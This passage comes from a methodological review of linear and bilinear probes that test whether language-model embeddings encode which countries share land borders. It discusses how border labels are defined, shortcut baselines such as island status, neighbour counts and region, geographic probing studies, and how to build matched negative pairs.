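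Rohweder and colleagues also suggest why such maps work for some relations and not others. On the newer model OLMo-3-7B, the map agreed with the model for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They used the neutral prompt "is known for", with no information about the relation, to measure how prominent each answer already was in the subject's vector. Across 28 relations, this prominence correlated with the map's agreement at 0.74. If the pattern extends to borders, a map might recover the neighbour a country is best known for and miss the rest. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* adds that the fit varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation, so one failed map would not be conclusive.

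A predicted vector can in principle be close to several neighbours at once, as Gupta and colleagues point out. Scoring a candidate by its dot product with the prediction gives

v·(Wu + b) = vᵀWu + v·b

which is a bilinear form plus a term for the candidate alone. So the obstacle is less the formula than the practice of training toward one target and checking one answer. Ravfogel and colleagues came part of the way by training linear maps on larger sets of facts and ranking every token in the vocabulary against the prediction. On subjects that the maps had not seen, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for films. A border version would rank all countries for France and count how many of its true neighbours come at the top.

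### Two maps that meet

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, transform both members of a pair, with a separate matrix for each, and ask whether the results cancel:

Lu + Rv = 0 exactly when the pair is related

Setting L = B and R = −B turns this into a learned distance of zero. The study tested 40 word relations in GloVe, RoBERTa and the newer ModernBERT, and measured how far related pairs were from zero when unrelated pairs had to be at least 1 away. Grammatical relations had no error. Encyclopedic relations, such as a country and its language, had average errors of 0.45 to 0.47, and relations such as part and whole had larger errors. The study concludes that relations with several partners per word are harder to encode linearly.

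Part of that result follows from algebra, whatever the vectors contain. Suppose the equation holds for France–Germany, Poland–Germany and Poland–Ukraine. The two pairs with Germany imply that L gives the same result for France as for Poland. Since the equation holds for Poland–Ukraine, it must also hold for France–Ukraine, even though France and Ukraine share no border. An exact fit is possible only if any two countries with one neighbour in common have all their neighbours in common, a condition that real borders violate almost everywhere.

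The zero errors may also be misleading because Nedumpozhimana and colleagues fitted and scored the matrices on the same pairs. Each relation between a word and its derived forms had 101 to 202 related pairs, while even the shortest vectors had 300 dimensions. With fewer pairs than dimensions, a matrix that gives zero errors will usually exist even for words paired at random.

### What comparisons on word relations found

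No published comparison of joining rules uses borders, but several use relations between words. Hakami and Bollegala (2017), in *Compositional Approaches for Representing Relations Between Words*, compared four rules without training a probe. They joined the vectors of the two words in each pair, then checked whether pairs with the same relation had similar joint vectors. One test used 374 multiple-choice analogies from an American college entrance exam, such as "ostrich is to bird as lion is to cat", where guessing gets about 20% right. Another test gave each pair one of 15 relations, using the relation of the most similar pair whose relation was already known.

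| Rule (Word2Vec vectors) | Exam analogies | Naming the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 41.8% | 87.4% |
| Concatenation | 38.1% | 83.7% |
| Sum | 31.1% | 79.3% |
| Elementwise product | 27.9% | 79.2% |

The difference performed best in nearly every comparison, across five kinds of word vector. The product did badly partly because multiplying two small numbers gives a smaller one, which left many entries close to zero. Hakami and Bollegala report that the product showed promise at completing a database of facts about entities, a task closer to identifying shared borders.

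These rankings shouldn't guide the choice of method for borders. The 15 relations come from *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues, 2015), which deliberately leaves out symmetric relations such as synonymy. According to the paper, the difference between two similar words should be small but has no consistent direction. The same is true of two neighbouring countries, so the data exclude the kind of relation for which subtraction fails.

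Their other main finding applies better to border probes. A classifier trained on difference vectors was very accurate when every pair had one of the 15 relations, but did poorly once they added random pairs, many of which had none. Training on artificial negative examples improved it substantially. A border probe always has to reject unrelated pairs, which is harder than telling "capital of" from "plural of". Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2023), in *RelBERT*, likewise describe difference vectors as noisy, with the nearest neighbours of a pair often having a different relation.

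Ushio and colleagues put both words into one sentence, take the model's vectors from that sentence, and fine-tune the model so that pairs with similar relations get similar vectors. The fine-tuned model scored 73% on the exam analogies. This method doesn't test two separate country vectors, because the model processes both names together. Fine-tuning also changes the model under study.

### How strong the probe should be

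A weak probe can miss information that the vectors contain. The additive probe would fail even on vectors that listed every neighbour by name. A strong probe can instead find a rule in the labels that the language model never represented. Hernandez and colleagues cite this risk as a reason for deriving their map from the model instead of training one. However, their method captures only how the model answers a particular prompt, and only where that process is close to linear. According to Hewitt, any trained probe shows whether a model encodes something in a form that this kind of probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it.

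For borders, the middle ground is a symmetric rule with few weights. One way to limit the weights is to compress each country's vector before combining the pair, for instance by keeping only the 20 directions in which the countries' vectors vary most. A symmetric bilinear form on 20 numbers has 210 weights plus a constant, fewer than the number of borders in the world. Compression may discard the directions that encode borders, so if the probe fails with 20 directions, it is worth trying 50, with 1,275 weights, before concluding that the information is missing.

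If only the neural network succeeds, the vectors may hold borders in a form that simpler rules can't express, or the network may have learned from the training labels which regions and countries tend to be labeled as neighbors. Training the same network on vectors that contain no geography, such as a random vector for each country, shows how accurate it can be from the labels alone.

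## What counts as a border, and what island status gives away

A border probe learns from pairs of countries labelled "yes" or "no". Most labels are easy to assign, but sources disagree about some pairs because they treat the sea, overseas territories and disputed states differently. The labels also affect how hard the test is, since they determine how many countries border no other country.

### Regions that touch

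On a map, a country is a region with an interior and a boundary. If A° is the interior of region A and ∂A is its boundary, two regions touch when

A° ∩ B° = ∅ and ∂A ∩ ∂B ≠ ∅

Two shapes touch if they share at least one boundary point but no interior points. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web page content, uses this definition for its property *geoTouches*. The definition comes from DE-9IM, a standard for comparing the interiors, boundaries and exteriors of two shapes. DE-9IM also records the dimension of each intersection, which is 0 for a point and 1 for a line. A researcher who wants to exclude contact at a single point can require the intersection of the two boundaries, ∂A ∩ ∂B, to have dimension 1.

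For countries, this extra condition changes almost nothing. Botswana and Zambia share about 150 metres of border in the Zambezi river, and Namibia and Zimbabwe don't touch, though geographers once thought all four countries met at one point there. The condition matters more for smaller areas, such as Arizona and Colorado, which meet only at a corner.

Anyone who computes border labels from map files also has to check how the files represent enclaves such as Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds. If South Africa's shape has a hole where Lesotho lies, the two shapes touch. If it has only an outer edge, the two interiors overlap, and a test for whether the shapes touch wrongly returns "no".

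The geometric definition has no time component. CIDOC CRM, a standard for describing museum and archive collections, includes a "borders with" relation that is symmetric, not transitive and purely spatial, so two places can border each other even if they never existed at the same time. By that definition, East Germany, which ceased to exist in 1990, borders the Czech Republic, which dates from 1993. Labels for a probe therefore need to be based on a map from a particular date. But a model's training text spans many dates, and may include many older documents in which Sudan borders Kenya, as it did until South Sudan became independent in 2011.

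### How one contest changed its answers

The LM-KBC contests show how much labels can vary. Participants use a language model to fill in a knowledge base, a database of facts. Given a country and the border relation, a system has to return all the country's neighbours.

*Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) describes an entry based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that won one of the contest's tracks in 2022. It reproduces some of the official answers, which list Iran and Saudi Arabia as neighbours of Bahrain, the United States as the neighbour of Cuba, and Venezuela as the neighbour of Dominica. All four borders run through the sea. The official answers for Fiji and Barbados were empty, although Barbados has a maritime boundary with Trinidad and Tobago that a court of arbitration settled in 2006. GPT-3 named Trinidad and Tobago as a neighbour of Barbados, and the contest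 counted this as an error.

These labels probably come from Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers edit. CityGraph's *shares border with (P47)* reproduces Wikidata's definition of the relation, which covers borders "either by land or water" and counts places that touch at a single point. If volunteers listed maritime neighbours for some islands but not others, the labels would look like the 2022 data.

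The 2022 answer for Serbia has a different problem. It includes both Kosovo and Albania, and no single map shows Serbia bordering both. If Kosovo is a separate country, it lies between Serbia and Albania, so those two don't touch. If Kosovo is part of Serbia, then Serbia borders Albania, but Kosovo can't be its neighbour.

The organisers later defined the relation more strictly. In the LM-KBC (2024) data, it is named "countryLandBordersCountry". *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) reports that for the following year's contest, the organisers queried Wikidata and then corrected the results by hand. The rules that AKBC (2026) published for the latest edition exclude maritime borders, such as Russia–Japan and Samoa–United States, and give island countries without a land border an empty answer. Under these rules, Bahrain has no neighbours instead of two. The contest now counts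 only "currently-recognised states" and ignores disputed border statements. It doesn't specify whose recognition counts, which leaves Kosovo's status unclear because only roughly half of the UN's members recognise it.

### Territories, disputed states and narrow water

Samoa appears in the 2026 rules because its neighbour across the sea, American Samoa, belongs to the United States. Overseas territories can create land borders too. If French Guiana counts as part of France, then France borders Brazil and Suriname. If the French half of the Caribbean island of Saint Martin counts too, France also borders the Netherlands, because the other half belongs to the Dutch kingdom. In a list with separate entries for these territories, the same borders belong to the territories rather than to France.

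Disputed states can disappear when a researcher combines a map with a list of codes. DataHub's *Country Polygons as GeoJSON* offers outlines from Natural Earth, a free set of maps that shows who controls territory in practice. Kosovo, Northern Cyprus and Somaliland have their own shapes but no official country code, so matching the shapes to a code list drops them. Somaliland separates Djibouti from the rest of Somalia on such a map, so dropping it also removes the border between Djibouti and Somalia. All the shapes without a code have the placeholder −99, so a researcher who groups shapes by code could create a single "country" that borders Serbia, Cyprus and Ethiopia.

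Some datasets treat a narrow stretch of water as a border. Awile (2013) converted a dataset from the Correlates of War project, which political scientists use to study conflict, into a list of neighbours. Two countries count as neighbours if they share a land or river border or if no more than 24 miles of water separate them, so Denmark and Sweden are neighbours, as are France and Britain. This definition is reasonable for a study of war, but a probe trained on these labels would learn something closer to "is near" than "shares a border". The data also describe the world of December 2006, before South Sudan became independent.

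Even land borders can change without a war. The CIA's *Field Listing* of international disputes includes one between Canada and Denmark over Hans Island, a barren rock between Canada and Greenland. In 2022 the two countries agreed to divide it, which gave Canada a second land neighbour. So a label for Canada and Greenland could have been correct when Liétard and colleagues ran their experiment and wrong a year later. They named no source for their border labels, so readers can't check how they handled any of these cases.

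### Counting the borders

Two lists of countries are useful for working out how common borders are. One is the UN's membership, which has stood at 193 since South Sudan joined in July 2011. The other is ISO 3166-1, the international standard for two-letter country codes such as FR and BR, which also covers dependencies and other territories. *ISO 3166 alpha-2 country codes* (Eggert, 2025) lists the codes as of 29 February 2024. The standard has 249 official entries, according to *ngdz countries*, a public package of country data. Liétard and colleagues also had 249 names, so they probably used this list or one derived from it.

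The counts below include borders along rivers and lakes, but not connections by sea, bridge or causeway. For the UN list, they also exclude overseas territories such as French Guiana. A place missing from a list isn't treated as part of any country on it, so Albania and Serbia don't count as neighbours on a list without Kosovo.

| List | Entries | Possible pairs | Pairs with a land border | Base rate | Borderless entries | Borderless share (s) |
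|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN members | 193 | 18,528 | 307 | 1.66% | 39 | 0.202 |
| ISO 3166-1 | 249 | 30,876 | 320 | 1.04% | 86 | 0.345 |

N entries form N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the base rate is the fraction of those pairs that have a border. The ISO count leaves out the borders on Hans Island and Märket. Märket is a tiny island that Sweden shares with Åland, a Finnish territory with its own ISO code. Including both borders would give 322 borders and 84 entries without one.

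As a rough check, IndexMundi's *World Disputes*, which reproduces text from the CIA's *World Factbook*, gives 325 international land boundaries for 195 states and 70 dependencies and other areas, along with 430 possible maritime boundaries. Many of the maritime boundaries are between countries that also share a land border, but counting the others would add many "yes" pairs and leave far fewer countries without a neighbour.

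Other choices about land borders have little effect on the base rate. For example, counting overseas territories as part of the states that govern them would add six pairs to the UN count: France with Brazil, Suriname and the Netherlands; Britain with Spain and Cyprus; and Denmark with Canada.

The choice of list matters more. Moving from the UN list to the ISO list adds 56 entries and 12,348 possible pairs, but only 13 borders. Palestine and Western Sahara have three each, French Guiana has two, and Gibraltar, the Holy See, Hong Kong and Macao have one each. The thirteenth border is between the two halves of Saint Martin. The other 47 new entries, such as Bermuda and Guam, border no other entry. They add many pairs that a probe can easily reject.

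### The island rule

A rule can answer "no" if either country is borderless and "yes" otherwise, without ever comparing the two. It is right about every pair that shares a border, because neither country in such a pair can be borderless. It is also right about any non-bordering pair that includes a borderless country.

If a share s of the countries is borderless, the chance that two randomly chosen countries both have borders is about (1 − s)². The rule wrongly accepts those pairs and correctly rejects the rest, a share of 1 − (1 − s)². When half of the test pairs are borders and the other half are random non-borders, its accuracy is

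½ × 1 + ½ × [1 − (1 − s)²] = 1 − (1 − s)²/2

This comes to 68% at s = 0.2 and 82% at s = 0.4. For the counted shares, the formula gives 68.2% for UN members and 78.6% for the ISO list. Counting the pairs directly gives 68.5% and 78.9%. The formula is slightly low because it treats the few real borders as negatives. The longer list therefore makes the rule about ten percentage points more accurate, although neither the rule nor the map has changed.

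The accuracies in the 2021 experiment ranged from 80.8% to 87.3%. If Liétard and colleagues used the ISO list, land borders, balanced classes and random negative pairs, a probe could have come within two points of their lowest score and nine of their highest just by recognising countries without land borders. They didn't report most of these details, so the comparison shows how much of the accuracy this shortcut could explain, not that the probes used it. A probe that had learned to compare regions could have had the same score. Labels that included maritime borders would also have weakened the shortcut, because fewer islands would have had no borders.

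The rule's high score depends on the balanced classes. Applied to every pair on the ISO list, it would answer "yes" 13,203 times, and 320 of those answers (2.4%) would be right. Knowing that neither country is borderless raises the chance of a border only from 1.0% to 2.4%, which is of little use for working out which countries share a border. In a balanced test, the rule scores almost 29 points above chance because more than half of the random negatives include a borderless entry.

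### Islands that do have borders

Some island countries have land borders. Haiti and the Dominican Republic share the island of Hispaniola, and Ireland and the United Kingdom share the island of Ireland. Indonesia borders Malaysia on Borneo, Timor-Leste on Timor and Papua New Guinea on New Guinea. Brunei, also on Borneo, borders Malaysia.

A model's vectors may well be more likely to encode "island" than "borderless", since texts often describe a country as an island and seldom mention that it has no land border. The accuracy of the cruder rule "no if either country is an island" therefore matters too. With Australia counted as an island, this rule wrongly rejects six real borders between UN members, all mentioned in the previous paragraph. But it also correctly rejects more non-borders than the "borderless" rule, such as Haiti–Poland and Indonesia–Peru, and is slightly more accurate overall.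 It scores 70.8% on the UN list and, with Antarctica also counted as an island, 80.4% on the ISO list, which is almost the same as the lowest score from 2021.

The six borders on islands can help show whether a probe relies on island status, because doing so gives the wrong answer for all six. If a probe accepts France–Spain and Kenya–Uganda but rejects Haiti–Dominican Republic and Ireland–United Kingdom, it has probably learned that islands have no neighbours. Six pairs are too few for a meaningful accuracy score, but anyone who trains a border probe can list its prediction for each pair.

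### Neighbour count

Countries with no borders are the extreme case, but countries with borders also differ widely in how many they have. Russia and China each border 14 UN members, while Portugal borders one. A probe can do well without any information about where these countries are, by predicting "yes" more often for China and "no" more often for Portugal.

Balancing the classes strengthens this shortcut. Suppose a dataset contains all 307 borders between UN members and 307 random non-bordering pairs. China appears in 14 of the borders and, on average, three of the non-borders, so "yes" is right for about 82% of the pairs that include China. Portugal appears in one border and about three non-borders, so "yes" is right for about 24% of its pairs, and it is never right for Iceland, which has no land borders.

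In a random network in which each country keeps its number of neighbours, the chance that A and B are linked is roughly

n_A × n_B / 2E

where n_A and n_B are the two neighbour counts and E is the total number of borders. For China and Russia this is 14 × 14/614, or 32%. For Portugal and Gambia, which borders only Senegal, it is 1/614, or less than 0.2%. This suggests the rule of answering "yes" when the product of the two counts is above some cut-off. The table compares its accuracy at a cut-off of 6 with that of the two island rules, again with equal numbers of borders and random non-borders.

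| Rule | UN members | ISO 3166-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "No" if either is borderless | 68.5% | 78.9% |
| "No" if either is an island | 70.8% | 80.4% |
| "Yes" if the neighbour counts multiply to more than 6 | 73.4% | 81.4% |

On the ISO list, the neighbour-count rule accepts 293 of the 320 borders and rejects 71% of the non-borders. The borders it misses include Portugal–Spain, Canada–United States and the one between the two Koreas. It also wrongly accepts China–Brazil. Accuracy stays between 81% and 82% for any whole-number cut-off from 4 to 9.

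That is slightly above the lowest score from 2021 and about six points below the highest. But the rule has the advantage of using the true neighbour counts. A probe would have to infer them from the vectors, or learn from the training pairs which countries tend to have "yes" labels, and would do either imperfectly.

An additive probe can express all three rules. The condition n_A × n_B > 6 is equivalent to log n_A + log n_B > log 6. For the island rules, each term can be −1 for a borderless or island country and 0 for any other, with a cut-off of −0.5.

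### Ways to remove the shortcuts

The easiest remedy is to report a single-country baseline, a predictor that uses facts about each country separately and nothing about the pair. The island and neighbour-count rules are both such baselines and take minutes to compute. An additive probe trained on the same vectors is a stricter baseline because it can also use facts the researcher hasn't thought of. The neighbour counts should come from the training pairs alone, because counts that include test pairs leak some of the test answers.

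A baseline measures the problem but doesn't remove it, and the pair probe's lead over the baseline may come from very few pairs. With about 120 test pairs, a six-percentage-point gap is about seven pairs. Scoring both probes on the same pairs makes the gap easier to interpret, but a test of this size would still miss a modest effect.

Another option is to drop the borderless countries. On the UN list this leaves 154 countries, 11,781 possible pairs and all 307 borders, so the researcher loses no positive examples. The borderless rule then gives "yes" for every pair and scores 50%. However, the test no longer covers whether the vectors distinguish countries without land borders, such as Iceland, from countries with them, such as Norway, which is part of knowing the map. The remaining 154 countries still differ in how many neighbours they have. Answering "yes" when the product of two countries'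 neighbour counts is above 16 is right about 67% of the time on balanced classes.

Matching the negatives removes more. One way to do this is to take two borders and exchange partners:

(France, Spain) and (Kenya, Uganda) become (France, Uganda) and (Kenya, Spain)

A researcher can create negatives by exchanging partners between two bordering pairs, keeping the new pairs if neither shares a border. After enough exchanges, every country appears in as many negatives as bordering pairs, so knowing that a pair includes China, which has many neighbors, or Portugal, which has one, no longer helps predict the answer. Countries without borders drop out because they have no bordering pairs to exchange. To match on island status too, the researcher can exchange partners only between pairs with the same island status. For example, (Dominican Republic, Haiti) and (Ireland, United Kingdom) become (Dominican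 Republic, United Kingdom) and (Ireland, Haiti), so each negative also contains two island countries.

An additive probe must get at least one of the four pairs in each exchange wrong, so its accuracy on such data can't exceed 75%. A pair probe that scores 90% on the same data must be comparing the two countries in some way.

Matched data no longer resemble the real world, so scores on them aren't comparable with results from random pairs such as those of 2021. Adding other conditions also makes exact matching difficult. For example, China needs 14 non-neighbours to balance its 14 neighbours, and there may not be enough that are also close to China and have a suitable number of neighbours.

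Researchers can also keep all the countries and score the pairs that include a borderless entry separately. Suppose a dataset from the ISO list has 320 borders and 320 random negatives. About 185 of the negatives include a borderless entry, and the other 135 don't. A probe with 85% accuracy gets 544 of the 640 pairs right. If it gets all 185 of the easy negatives right, it must get 359 of the remaining 455, or 79%. Always answering "yes" on those 455 pairs would score 70%. The probe beats that by nine points, compared with its 35-point lead over chance on the full dataset.

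Separate scores require no change to the training data, but they make the test groups small. A 20% test set from these 640 pairs would contain only about 27 negatives in which both countries have borders, and accuracy on 27 pairs can have a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points either way. Repeating the random split and averaging the results would help. For pairs with a borderless member, the correct answer is always "no", so accuracy measures only how often the probe wrongly predicts a border, and a probe that always predicted "no" would score 100%.

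None of these remedies controls for distance. France–Uganda and Kenya–Spain match the real borders in neighbour count, but each pairs countries on different continents, so a probe can reject both by region alone. Ruling that out requires pairs of nearby countries that don't share a border, such as Estonia and Lithuania.

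## Telling borders apart from distance, region and word association

Neighbouring countries tend to be on the same continent, lie close together, share a language and appear in the same texts. A probe that detects any one of these relations will therefore score well on a border test. Unlike island status and neighbour count, these are facts about a pair of countries, so an additive baseline can't expose the problem because it never compares the two.

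### How far region alone goes

The United Nations divides the world into five statistical regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. Of the 307 borders between UN members, 296 are between countries in the same region. The other 11 are Russia's borders with six Asian countries, Turkey's with Greece and Bulgaria, and those between Spain and Morocco, Egypt and Israel, and Indonesia and Papua New Guinea. Only 21% of the pairs that don't share a border are in the same region. The table shows how well two simple rules identify borders when tested on equal numbers of bordering pairs and randomly chosen non-bordering pairs.

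| Rule | UN members | ISO 3166-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if both are in the same region | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| "Yes" if both are in the same region and neither is borderless | 90.8% | 93.2% |

If the 2021 test pairs were as assumed for the island rule, a rule with no information about which places share a border did better than all six sets of vectors, the best of which reached 87.3% accuracy. The probes may have made imperfect use of something better than region, but the scores are not evidence that they did.

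As with the island rule, the high score comes from the choice of test pairs. Of the 6,322 same-region pairs in the full ISO list, only 308 (4.9%) share a border.

### Coordinates from single places

To use region or distance as a shortcut, a probe needs vectors that contain location. There is plenty of evidence that they do, nearly all of it from single places. Gurnee and Tegmark took 39,585 places from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and kept only places whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. They ran each name through the Llama-2 models and fitted a ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

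‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A holds the vectors, Y holds the true latitudes and longitudes, and λ penalises large weights. The probe's score is R², the share of the variance in the coordinates that its predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. On places not used to fit the probe, R² was 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Replacing the regression with a small neural network raised R² by at most 0.02.

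Even very small models encode some geography. On nearly the same places, Godey and colleagues got an R² of 0.34 from a version of Pythia with 14 million parameters and 0.75 from one with 2.8 billion. Errors were smaller for places in countries whose names appear often in the training text, though the correlation was mild. Errors also varied more between countries in larger models, relative to the average error.

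Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time and measured its error as the share of other places it put closer to a place's true location than the place itself. Leaving out the country raised that share from 7% to about 16 or 17%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

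### The same test with static embeddings

Barenholtz reran this test in 2026 on the same places and with the same split, using averaged static word vectors. R² was 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText, compared with 0.79 for the Wikipedia article vectors. A predictor that was given only each place's true country, and returned the average position of that country's training places, reached 0.96. So a probe that does not distinguish between places in the same country can still score higher than any Llama-2 model did.

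Within countries, every set of vectors did poorly. For latitude, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. Leaving out whole continents made the results even worse. The R² for latitude and longitude fell to −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, and to −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors, so both did worse than guessing the average.

The continent result is compatible with the country result. A probe trained without labels from Poland still has labels from Germany and Ukraine, so it can interpolate. A probe trained without labels from the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training range, and a linear probe may fail at that even if the vectors contain a decent map. The continent result does show that the probe's success depends heavily on having labels from nearby places.

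Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding can't distinguish an internal map from word association, not that language models lack a map. He calls the article vectors an "existence proof" rather than a fair competitor, because each place is already identified for them and they were trained on Wikipedia, which is also where the places came from. The largest language model tested had 7 billion parameters, and the comparison leaves out experiments that change a model's vectors. The paper dates from autumn 2026, and nobody appears to have published a reply yet.

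R² also overstates how useful the static vectors are for studying borders. On the places that both cover, the median error was about 760 km for Llama-2-7B and about 2,450 km for the article vectors. That difference could determine whether a probe can tell one Baltic country from another. Neither study can settle this, because both test single places rather than pairs.

Barenholtz also removed from Llama's vectors everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe explained almost none of the variance in coordinates, but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23. The original probe had fitted the large differences between countries at the expense of the small ones within them. A border probe trained on random negatives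 could likewise fit region and miss finer information that the vectors contain.

### Why word counts produce a map

In Gurnee and Tegmark's framing, a model holds either a mass of superficial statistics or a coherent picture of the world. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that the first can produce the second. They start from how often two words occur near each other, compared with what chance would give:

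PMI(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) )

P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j in the same stretch of text, and PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Methods like Word2Vec produce vectors whose dot products approximate PMI. Karkada and colleagues prove that if places lie on a regular grid and the PMI of two places depends only on the distance between them, the strongest directions in the vectors are waves that vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can recover coordinates from a fairly small number of them.

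Real places don't lie on a grid, so a numerical check used the 48 contiguous US states. It assumed that how often two states are mentioned together depends only on the distance between their centres. This distance model had no information about which states touch, yet it gave broad patterns much like those in word vectors and in a language model's internal vectors. A map-like arrangement is therefore not evidence that the vectors encode borders, although their weaker directions could still do so.

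The map can also form without text that mentions the two places together. Karkada and colleagues removed all counts of months appearing together from Wikipedia's word statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words like "ski" appear more often with some months than with others. They argue that the same holds for geography but didn't test it. If they are right, the vectors for Chad and Niger could end up close together even if no sentence named both, because both countries appear with words such as "Sahel".

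### Distorted maps and regional patterns

These vectors reflect distance better on some continents than on others. In *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) tested how well the distance between two cities predicts the cosine difference between their vectors, using the 50 largest cities on each continent. For Llama 3, R² was 0.27 in Asia, 0.18 in Europe and 0.08 in Africa. The vectors of African cities were often closer to those of Western cities than to those of neighbouring cities, and the vectors of cities in Oceania were oddly close to those of cities in the rest of the world.

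A probe that relies on proximity in the vectors may fail more often in Africa, which has about a third of the borders between UN members. However, a trained probe can pick out the directions that carry location, whereas raw cosine gives equal weight to everything in the vector. A border study would benefit from reporting accuracy by continent.

Countries can also have similar vectors because their cultures are similar. In *The Culture Within*, countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey, an international poll, tended to have similar vectors, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.52 across three models. Those vectors came from questions about social norms, which probably strengthened the correlations. Neighbours often have similar cultures, so a border probe could also pick up cultural similarity.

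De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, looked for location information without predicting coordinates. They gave Mistral-7B about 20,000 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four US states, and calculated Moran's I for each neuron in three layers. This statistic is near 0 when a neuron's values show no spatial pattern and near 1 when nearby places have very similar values. About 15% of the neurons scored at least 0.3. When they broke one layer's vectors down into 32,768 simpler features, only 67 reached that level. However, more than 99% of the features never responded to any of the names, so those 67 are a much larger share of the features that did respond.

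Their prompts included the region, as in "Loughborough, England", and they averaged the vectors for all the words in the prompt, so places in England had part of their vector in common regardless of what the model had learned about them. Some patterns went beyond what the prompts stated, such as a feature that was high across southern Italy although the prompts named only provinces. A border test should keep region words out of the sentences around a country's name.

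A border depends on a country's outline, and the only recent test of outlines concerns France. Decoupes and Guille, in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (2026), asked models for the coordinates of French cities and joined those near the edge into an outline. Mistral-Small-24B was off by 87 km on average. Some smaller models omitted the minus sign on western longitudes, which put Brittany east of the Greenwich meridian and ruined the outline.

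They also fitted linear probes to the vectors of 100 cities and tested them on 900 others. The predictions were clearly better when they asked the model where the city was before taking the city's vector, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found that this made little difference. The two studies used different layers and different models, so anyone testing borders should try prompts with and without the question.

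The pattern may disappear at the scale of neighbourhoods. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, grouped the internal vectors that three recent models produced for the locations of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. When the models had no extra training, the groups were scattered almost at random across the map. This is weak evidence about countries, whose names appear in text far more often than the locations of individual listings.

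### Why distance between centres misleads

The simplest rule based on distance is to predict that two countries share a border when their centres are closer than some cut-off. It works badly for large countries such as Russia, whose centre is about 4,460 km from Norway's and 2,900 km from North Korea's, though it borders both. A cut-off high enough to include Russia and Norway would also include most pairs of countries in Europe.

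It helps to adjust for size by treating each country as a disc of the same area, with radius √(area/π), and subtracting both radii from the distance between the centres. This reduces the gap between Russia and North Korea to about 370 km, but still leaves about 1,800 km between Russia and Norway, because their border lies at the far end of both countries.

Size and location are both facts about a single country. A probe that extracts them from two countries' vectors can calculate the gap between the countries and predict many borders correctly, even if the model doesn't represent borders.

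### Near non-neighbours

A near non-neighbour is a pair of countries that lie close together but don't touch. To build a test from these, a researcher can swap partners between bordering pairs, as in the matching method for neighbour counts, but only within one part of the world. For example, Estonia–Latvia and Lithuania–Poland become Estonia–Lithuania and Latvia–Poland. The table adds a second group, Mexico and three Central American countries, all with Spanish as their main language. Distances are approximate.

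| Pair | Land border? | Distance between centres | Gap between discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia–Latvia | Yes | 230 km | −30 km |
| Lithuania–Poland | Yes | 520 km | 60 km |
| Estonia–Lithuania | No | 350 km | 90 km |
| Latvia–Poland | No | 640 km | 180 km |
| Honduras–Nicaragua | Yes | 280 km | −120 km |
| Guatemala–Mexico | Yes | 1,490 km | 510 km |
| Guatemala–Nicaragua | No | 630 km | 240 km |
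| Honduras–Mexico | No | 1,850 km | 870 km |

Both countries are in the same region in all eight pairs, so the region rule gets four right, the same as guessing. Language doesn't help in the second group. A cut-off on the distance between centres gets at most six right, and so does an additive probe, because it must make a mistake in each group of four. A cut-off of 75 km on the gap between discs gets seven right, two of them narrowly, and misses only Guatemala–Mexico. Location and size can therefore explain a good deal even in a test built with some care.

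If near non-neighbours are defined as countries exactly two borders apart, the definition also needs a limit on distance. Estonia and Lithuania are two borders apart, with Latvia between them, but so are Norway and North Korea, with only Russia between them.

The probe's training set, like its test set, should include pairs of nearby countries that don't share a border. If every negative example in training is a distant pair like Fiji and Poland, the probe can separate neighbours from non-neighbours by region alone. If it then classified Estonia and Lithuania as neighbours, the error would be better evidence of a gap in the training set than of missing border information in the vectors.

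### Baselines for a border probe

Each baseline below predicts whether two places share a border from information other than the border itself. All of them should be evaluated on the same test pairs as the probe.

| Baseline | What it uses for each pair |
|---|---|
| Region and language | Whether the countries are in the same region, and whether they have a language in common |
| True distance | The real distance between centres, with both areas |
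| Decoded distance | The distance between the coordinates that a probe extracts from the same two vectors |
| Joint mentions | The PMI of the two names in a large body of text |
| Static embeddings | Static vectors for the two countries, with the same joining rule and training pairs |

Data on distance and region already exist. *Joint modelling of national cultures accounting for within and between-country heterogeneity* (2023), a statistical study of survey answers, takes its country pairs from the CEPII gravity database, which economists use to study trade. The variables include the distance between the countries' largest cities, whether the countries are on the same continent, whether they share an official or primary language, and whether at least 9% of the people in each speak the same language. Measuring from the largest cities avoids placing Russia's centre in sparsely populated Siberia,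 but it still makes Russia seem far from North Korea, which it borders, because Moscow is a long way from there.

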